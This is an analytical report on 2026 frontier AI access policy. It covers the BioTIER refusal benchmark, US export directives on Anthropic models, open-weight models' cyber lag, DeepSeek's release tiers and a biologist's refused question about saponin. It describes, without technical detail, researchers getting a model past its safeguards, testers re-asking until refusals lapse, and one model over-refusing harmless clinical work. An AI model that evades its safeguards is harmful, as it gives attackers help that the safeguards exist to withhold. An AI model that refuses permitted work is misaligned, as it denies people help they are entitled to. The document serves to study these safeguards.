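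### BioTIER, a test of both kinds of mistake

The BioTIER benchmark includes both dangerous questions and harmless ones that a model should answer. If every question were dangerous, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts by hand and had to agree on each one in three rounds of review.

| Group of prompts | Number | What a model should do |
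|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse practically everyone |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including some close to the boundary | 144 | Answer everyone |

The experts varied the length, tone and directness of the prompts so that a model can't pass by reacting to alarming words. Some prompts sound academic, others sound casual, and some don't name the organism.

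SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the hazardous prompts, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The most cautious open-weight model refused less than half, so a person refused by a closed model can often turn to an open-weight one. Nearly every model answered nearly every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. The most cautious models did somewhat worse on these prompts, mostly because they refused some that were close to the boundary with hazardous ones.

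These results suggest that a developer can block a lot of dangerous content without blocking much else. The best example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose refusals of hazardous prompts rose by almost 30% within three months, after Google added a check outside the model. It still answered as many harmless prompts as before. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer hazardous prompts, so a score measured at launch can be out of date within three months.

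BioTIER is less suitable for measuring how often harmless requests are wrongly flagged, which is what Fable's users complained about. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of typical requests would have about a one in four chance of passing 144 of them without a mistake, so the test could easily miss the difference between the first two rows of the invented example. SecureBio's harmless prompts are harder than typical requests, so mistakes are more likely to show up, but the error rate on them is a poor measure of how often ordinary users run into mistakes. The benchmark also doesn't yet test jailbreaks or the quality of the answers.

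### A fault in GPT-6.2 Astra before release

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a domain block can depend on a single layer. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the public release.

An early variant with its biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Comparable early versions of previous models had refused every such request. The new model sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping, which SecureBio considered risky because the advice could still apply to the dangerous material.

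SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October. A week later, OpenAI supplied the corrected variant, which refused all the requests behind those findings. Versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so even with the faulty version, an ordinary customer would have had to get past the classifiers to receive an answer.

The fault still mattered because some people get past classifiers, and developers switch them off for approved users. A model that has learned to refuse the worst requests gives some protection in both cases. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have recorded a perfect score and missed the problem. But SecureBio's result covers one class of request, and OpenAI knew which class when it corrected the model, so the corrected model's perfect score is weaker evidence about other dangerous requests.

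### Whether a domain block protects the amateur

Anthropic designed Fable's biology blocks to stop people who want to make weapons. The blocks can also protect an amateur whose project endangers mainly himself, if he needs the model's help and gives up when he doesn't get it. If he goes ahead anyway, the blocks may deprive him of warnings as well as instructions.

The handover reduces this problem. In Claude's app, the man who poisoned himself with a salt substitute would at least have got an answer, probably from Opus in June and possibly from Fable after the August change. Either model's answer might have included a warning, which the handover notice would not have done.

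Someone whose mixture is giving off fumes in his kitchen is more likely to ask about toxicology, which still triggers the handover. In Claude's app, Opus can tell him to leave the room. In another company's product, he may get only an error message if its developers haven't arranged for a second model to answer. A developer could prevent this by exempting emergency advice from every block.

The domain blocks don't protect people at risk of self-harm who ask about other subjects. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions that accompany every conversation on claude.ai, its own chat service. Chatbots that other companies build on Fable don't come with those instructions, so a teenager using one depends on whatever instructions that company has written.

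## The US government's choice of early users in June 2026

The US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 three days after the model went on public sale. Until then, American developers had chosen their own early users. Over the following weeks, officials took part in choosing the early users of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without publishing any criteria.

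### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed a much less restrictive order. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Participating developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

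The framework covers a model if its cybersecurity capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models pass it. Capabilities in biology and chemistry don't count, so the framework would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. The public therefore waits for the government's review and then for the partners' head start, which the order does not limit. Some press accounts, such as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

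Under the order, early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't define "trusted partner", require partners to be American, or give rejected companies a way to appeal. It also states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Two other provisions may do more for defenders. One directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The other sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Project Glasswing's members had found flaws much faster than anyone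 repaired them, so help with patches was probably more urgent than another list of early users.

### The directive against foreign nationals

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

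The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing members who had it, though they could keep using older models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no details of the security concern, and officials for presenting their evidence only verbally. The company wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts.

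Restricting foreigners' access was an odd remedy for weak safeguards, because a trick that gets past them works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to distinguish American users from foreign ones, Americans could have kept using a model that the government considered compromised. The most likely explanation is that the Commerce Department used the power it already had under export law, which deals with access by foreigners.

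### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that an export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

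Lawyers doubted that asking a chatbot a question involves an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user never sees the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of online software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

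The department's best reply is probably that someone can copy part of the technology without seeing the weights. They can do this through distillation, which means collecting enough of a model's answers and training a rival model on them. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy from software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, with great effort, yet the rule on exports to foreigners inside the country does not cover compiled programs.

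The scope of the directive was also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the directive covered Canadians and Britons as well. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking about the use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to annul the directive. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

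### The decisions of 26 June and the general releases

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic then restored access to the model for a set of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure.

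Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the same weights as Mythos 5 and much stronger safeguards. This decision makes sense if officials trusted a few known defenders more than they trusted any safeguard to prevent misuse by the general public. Keeping Fable 5 offline still hurt users who had no interest in hacking.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were. AsiaOne reports that there were roughly 20 and that OpenAI named none of them. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so withholding Terra protected hardly anyone unless it was unusually good at hacking for its general ability.

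Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing these customers. AsiaOne says the Trump administration approved them, and Quartz (2026) calls the result a government-curated access list. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. These accounts could all be true in a narrow sense, since officials can leave the release to the company and still have a say in who is on the list.

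Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available in early July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated it. The approved customers had access about two weeks before everyone else. Given how long patches took in Glasswing, even a customer who found a serious flaw on the first day would barely have had time to fix it. The delay was more useful for giving the government time to test the model.

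### The case for the government's intervention, and Stamos's objection

Officials had reason to be nervous after Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought the alarm was partly justified. Fable 5 gave the public access to that model's successor, with only safeguards to make it safe, and within days someone reported a gap in them. A short suspension while experts checked the report would have been a defensible precaution.

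Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, O'Brien reports. He added that practically nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government with concerns about its moves, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026).

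Anthropic's tests support Stamos. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but anyone with access to those models and the report could repeat the comparison.

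The tests show that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but they don't rule out that the same trick could have gotten something more dangerous out of Fable 5. Nobody has published evidence that it did, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and judged both versions extraordinarily strong.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious such a weakness must be before a government should step in. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a weakness on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow (its uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on uplift. A published scale would have let both sides debate severity as well as trust, though a government would be unwise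 to let the companies alone decide what score justifies a suspension.

OpenAI complied with the government's request but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, defenders and partners abroad. The company had limited its own cybersecurity models to vetted customers, so it accepts selecting users in some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was different because it was a general-purpose model, and OpenAI rated it below "Critical" for cybersecurity. Restricting access delayed people who wanted to use it for accounting or genetics as much as it delayed hackers.

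Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without law, process or oversight. The administration did treat the two companies differently, giving Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. At least part of the difference is because Fable 5 was already on sale and Sol was not. Some suspicion of a grudge was still natural, since Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court after the Pentagon declared it a security risk.

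### Competence, trustworthiness and nationality

The government could choose early users for their competence in defence, their trustworthiness or their nationality. Each criterion protects different people, and a person may easily meet one but not another.

| Criterion | Whom it mainly protects | A good user it may exclude | A dangerous user it may admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence in defence | Everyone who relies on the repaired software, in any country | A clinic with no security staff | A skilled thief |
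| Trustworthiness | People whom misuse or a leak would harm | An honest researcher whom no institution will vouch for | An insider with a clean record |
| Nationality | The United States, against foreign spies and armed forces | A Canadian engineer who defends an American power grid | An American criminal |

Choosing early users by competence best fits the order's stated purpose of protecting infrastructure. Those users also have to be trustworthy, because the skills needed to repair a system can also be used to break into it.

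Nationality has some value as a supplementary criterion. A foreign government can put pressure on its citizens, and American courts can do little about a spy who stays abroad. Restricting foreigners may also slow distillation by rival laboratories, which would protect American companies' lead as well as national security. But the export rules define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A restriction based on this definition excludes engineers from allied countries who are on work visas, without stopping Americans recruited by foreign intelligence services.

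A ban on foreign users stops only the foreign attackers who can't evade it. Let s be the share of attackers who are foreign, and e the share of those who get in anyway with a stolen account, a front company or an American accomplice. The ban then stops s(1 − e) of all attackers. If 70% are foreign and 80% of those get in anyway (both figures are invented), it stops 14%. The ban is aimed at attackers who work for well-funded intelligence services, and they have the best chance of evading it.

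Enforcement burdens Americans too, because a developer would have to ask every user for proof of nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the developer's customers would also have to find out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the model indirectly, through a sales platform or programming tool that passes requests to it.

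The second letter dealt with this sensibly for the few organisations it covered. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of trusted partners, relying on the employer's standing instead of each employee's nationality. Outsiders still can't tell how he picked the partners.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced at the beginning of August that the framework was complete. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish it, and that the public and much of the industry still don't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. These are reasonable precautions against theft and insiders, but a utility company can't learn from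 them whether it qualifies.

Companies have been trying to get on the whitelist anyway. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Secret criteria encourage lobbying even if officials apply them honestly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes. The standards agency NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Research centres that work for the government, and take no money from AI developers, would check the classified assessments, because the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it. The outside check would take time and money, but publishing criteria would take very little of either. A government can keep its tests secret, so that developers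 can't train a model to look harmless on them, and still publish what it expects of a trusted partner such as a power company.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These terms do not determine who gets a model first.

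The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. By then officials were also helping to review new applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access. The licensing label conflicts with the order's text but fits the companies' position fairly well, because a developer that has watched a competitor's product disappear in an evening will hesitate to decline a voluntary request.

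### Allied countries

Anthropic extended Project Glasswing abroad on the day Trump signed the order. Ten days later, the directive barred the foreign members from Mythos 5. The approval of 26 June covered only American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government when the controls ended. In September, only American organisations had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1.

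*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, concludes that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models before release. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access, but under a published law. The American threshold is classified, and the US government sees the model before any other country does. RUSI also expects that a company without an agreed industry standard to cite will find it hard to resist its own government's terms, whatever it has promised customers in Europe.

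Allies do benefit from patches. If an American supplier uses Mythos 5 to repair an operating system, a hospital in Germany gets the same update as one in Ohio. The loss is greater for software that American companies neither write nor use, such as a national tax system, because no early user has a reason to examine it, while attackers who later get an equally capable model will.

Anton Leicht predicted much of this before June in *Cut Off*. He expected new models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, mostly American, and only later to everyone else. He gave two reasons besides the fear of misuse. Computing power is scarce, so serving a foreign customer means not serving someone at home, and an administration that controls access will be tempted to use it as leverage in unrelated trade disputes. The events of June bear out his forecast about security and government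 control, but they are not evidence about computing power, which played no part in the directive.

Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy and good terms for data centres in return for contractual guarantees of access. A company that broke the contract would lose the electricity for an expensive data centre. Such a contract would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey the directive whatever it had promised abroad. He answers that companies with money at stake overseas would lobby against such orders. That might shorten a suspension or deter the next one, but 90 minutes is too little time for lobbying.

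Some countries are seeking independence instead. RUSI reports that British firms, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, plan to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed measures to build up Europe's own computing infrastructure. Both efforts will take years and may not catch up. Building on open-weight models is quicker, and once a government has downloaded such a model, the US Commerce Department can't cut off its access. Singapore's national programme has built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

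## Open-weight models that anyone can download

Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen's weights, which allows both Singapore and criminals to build on the model. Every restriction in the earlier cases faces the objection that someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download another company's model, and nobody can then monitor how they use it or take it back. If that model is as good as the one they wanted, the restriction protects nobody, while honest users still have to show their passports, wait for approval or put up with refusals.

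The objection is weaker the further open models trail closed ones, and that gap is larger in some skills than in others.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier overall, counting from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one of similar ability. The lag in a dangerous domain can be much longer or shorter.

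In July, Britain's AI Security Institute published a measurement specific to cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each need a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from long attacks on AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

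The headline range understates V4-Pro's lag. On the main network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models for cybersecurity, so V4-Pro's lag there must have been longer than seven months.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. It judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On CAISI's tests, the best open model of June was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

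Refusals and prices do little to discourage anyone from switching to open-weight models. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, and notes that anyone who runs the model themselves can circumvent them. One long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model. At advertised prices, the same attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

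A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions are good evidence of interest, but they don't show how many attacks the model has made possible.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AISI warned that its figures don't predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. The release of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in August partly answers that question. Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own comparison with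 Claude Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in a six-hour test (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247 |

A company has an incentive to choose tests that flatter its model, so the two tests that GLM-5.3 lost are more credible than the one it won. Independent evidence also supports a gap in the ability to exploit flaws. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. K3's safeguards didn't interfere with the tests.

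If Z.ai's figures are right, blocking a model from finding flaws now denies attackers very little, but blocking exploit development still denies them a good deal. Anthropic's September revision of Fable makes the same distinction by letting the public search code for flaws but not write exploits.

The imbalance also helps defenders who can't get Mythos. A small security firm can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws, and it can often repair them without an exploit. Z.ai says it has documented 2,436 vulnerabilities, so the company is now adding to the repairs that overworked maintainers have to make.

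According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners at first, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Two weeks may have been long enough to test the model, but it was much too short for defenders to prepare for it.

### The head start in days

Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a public model of about the same strength, 63 days later, on 9 June. Fable 5's cybersecurity blocks were on, so defenders had a 63-day head start over attackers who could defeat the blocks at once. Their head start over other attackers lasted until an open model caught up. If open models lag by four to seven months, that would happen between 7 August and 7 November, 122 to 214 days after defenders got Mythos Preview.

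GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months after the launch. If its test scores carry over to real software, the head start in finding flaws fell within that range. The head start in developing exploits lasted longer.

The table subtracts the time needed to write and install a patch from each head start, which leaves the time available to find the flaw. Writing a patch is assumed to take two weeks, the Glasswing average for a serious flaw. The installation times are invented. One user installs patches within a week, and the other, perhaps a hospital that can rarely switch off its systems, takes three months.

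| When attackers get an equal model | Head start | Time left to find the flaw, fast installer | Time left to find the flaw, slow installer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, if they defeat Fable's blocks at once | 63 days | 42 days | None |
| 7 August, after a four-month lag | 122 days | 101 days | 18 days |
| 7 November, after a seven-month lag | 214 days | 193 days | 110 days |

The first 63 days do not protect the slow installer. Any protection it gets comes from the blocks on Fable 5, which may have added another 59 to 151 days, and from the lag in open models. Even the shortest head start would have protected the fast installer fairly well, if someone found its flaws early and a programmer was free to fix them.

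Programmers were mostly unavailable to patch flaws. Nearly seven months after the launch, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of those Anthropic had reported to them, so even the longest head start in the table would have ended with most of them still unpatched.

Delaying access is worthwhile while open models are clearly worse at the particular task and defenders are using the time to install patches. If an open model finds flaws as well as the restricted one, the restriction no longer protects people, because a criminal can download the open model the same day. The restriction then burdens honest testers more than criminals, because testers may have to obey a client's ban on Chinese models or wait two months for their employer's lawyers to approve one, and criminals ignore such rules.

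A user who is denied early access to a restricted model loses little if she is free to use an equivalent open one. The same is true of the defenders whom the R Street Institute worried about. An equivalent open model can help attackers while leaving defenders badly off only if something other than its quality, such as a contract or a lack of staff, keeps defenders from using it.

The same calculation applies to each new frontier model. Attackers who rely on downloadable models remain some months behind the frontier. Defenders who get each new model early can stay ahead of them only if they finish one batch of repairs before the next arrives.

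These dates can't be applied to biology, because AISI says its results allow no inference about other capabilities. Seven months would also be too short for a vaccination campaign. A restriction on help with pathogens therefore depends more on whether developers publish the weights of dangerous models than on when they do.

### A refused question about soap

Biologists who get too many refusals are already trying open models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a blog post from 24 September, describes a small comparison by the researcher Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham. Quick wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, and why the method works best in very salty liquid. Laboratories use this method to remove human DNA so that they can identify the remaining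 microbes.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did all four open-weight models, and Quick graded the reports.

| Model | Effort setting | Quick's grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 75% | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | High | 75% | $0.61 |
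| GLM-5.3 | High | 70% | $0.30 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | High | 70% | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | High | 60% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | Refused | $0.02 |

The comparison used a single prompt and one grader, who also wrote the question. The two best grades went to models on their maximum setting, which Constantinides and Quick didn't try with Opus 5. On the high setting, none of the open models beat Opus 5. So the comparison can't establish that open models are better at biology, but it shows that a specialist with a harmless clinical question could get a good answer elsewhere for five cents.

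Opus 5.5's refusal protected nobody in this case, and it barely inconvenienced Quick. Refusals are more disruptive in longer work, where a model reads papers, writes code and analyses results for hours. Constantinides warns that researchers in areas Anthropic's classifier treats as risky will need a backup model to finish tasks that Claude refuses. A biologist who needs a backup often enough may stop paying for Claude, and Anthropic would then see none of her requests, including the ones it would have wanted to check.

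Open models are also permissive on dangerous questions, which the comparison does not cover. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. But a model that refuses less often does not necessarily know more, and someone who wants to make a weapon gains from switching to an open model only if its answers are good enough to work.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

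The supply of substitutes depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, one of the best known, published a summary of its policy on severe risks from its models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in each of these areas and assigns it one of three levels. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) set out the conditions.

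| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis of the remaining risk, strict safeguards and a committee's approval; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | The same analysis and approval, plus a documented margin between the remaining risk and the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable |

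If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It may also withhold the weights and offer the model only through its own website and API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for hosted access doesn't count as approval to release the weights, or vice versa. DeepSeek hasn't announced plans to withhold any particular model, and it says it remains committed to open weights.

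DeepSeek tests every model without its online service's filters before publishing it, because those filters don't come with the download. This is the right approach, but someone who downloads a model can also retrain it to remove the refusals it learned. OpenAI ran a stronger test that allowed for this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company deliberately retrained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, and released it after concluding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Hundreds of versions without safeguards soon appeared.

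The people who judge the results work mostly for DeepSeek. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. The committee must approve the weights of any model at L2 or above. DeepSeek says its limits rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. The safety margin for L3 has to be documented, but only internally, so an outsider who disagreed with a decision would have no published figure to dispute.

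Under the L1 rule, DeepSeek treats a model as adding little danger if a stronger one is already available for download, which makes the substitution objection company policy. That is reasonable for one release, but DeepSeek's reference points move. If a less careful company publishes a model as strong as the frontier, anything slightly weaker drops to L1. The upper boundary also rises whenever a closed model improves. A model equal to Mythos Preview would have been at L3 in April, but could have dropped to L2 after American companies released something better, even though the software it could attack might be no safer. A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, would prevent this drift.

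The policy is still a big change. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation. The Bulgarian report cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. It also reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks.

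Weakening a model before publication is a promising way to limit misuse without controlling users, but the effect may not last. Özcan and colleagues note that critics say such techniques either damage useful abilities or fail against people who try to undo them.

*Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, proposes levels of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. DeepSeek's policy has such levels, but so far only the company itself reviews the evidence that its models are safe.

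### The amateur with a downloaded model

An amateur whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses can switch to an open-weight model as easily as an attacker can. If he runs it on his own computer, nobody is watching for signs of distress, and no company can correct the model if it gives bad advice. OpenAI retired the version of ChatGPT that Sam Nelson had used, but people can keep using a downloaded model for as long as they want.

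A downloaded model may also give worse safety advice, though nobody seems to have tested this for amateurs. There is a little evidence in the biologists' comparison, where Quick found the facts in every answer highly accurate, but the models often repeated one of two mistaken claims from the literature, and he criticised Opus 5 for a similar lapse. He noticed because he is a specialist, and an amateur would probably have believed all the reports equally, whichever company had made the model. Versions that strangers have altered to remove every safeguard are more worrying, because the alteration may remove useful warnings along with the refusals.

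Whether blocking the closed model protects amateurs depends on how many of them switch. Let s be the share of refused amateurs who go to an open model, c the share of users whom the closed model's answers would lead to injury, and o the same share for the open model. If everyone else gives up, the block prevents injuries on balance only if

s < c / o

Suppose, using invented figures, that the closed model's answers lead to injury in 5% of cases and the open model's in 10%. Blocking then reduces injuries only if fewer than half of the refused amateurs switch to the open model. With 1,000 amateurs, answering everyone leads to 50 injuries. If the closed model refuses them all and 300 switch, there are 30 injuries, and if 700 switch, there are 70. Some people would also go ahead with no model at all, which further weakens the case for blocking.

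The better the closed model's safety advice is than what the amateur would find elsewhere, the more a refusal can harm him. This makes it more important to exempt warnings and emergency advice from the block, since the amateur may never ask the open model for them.
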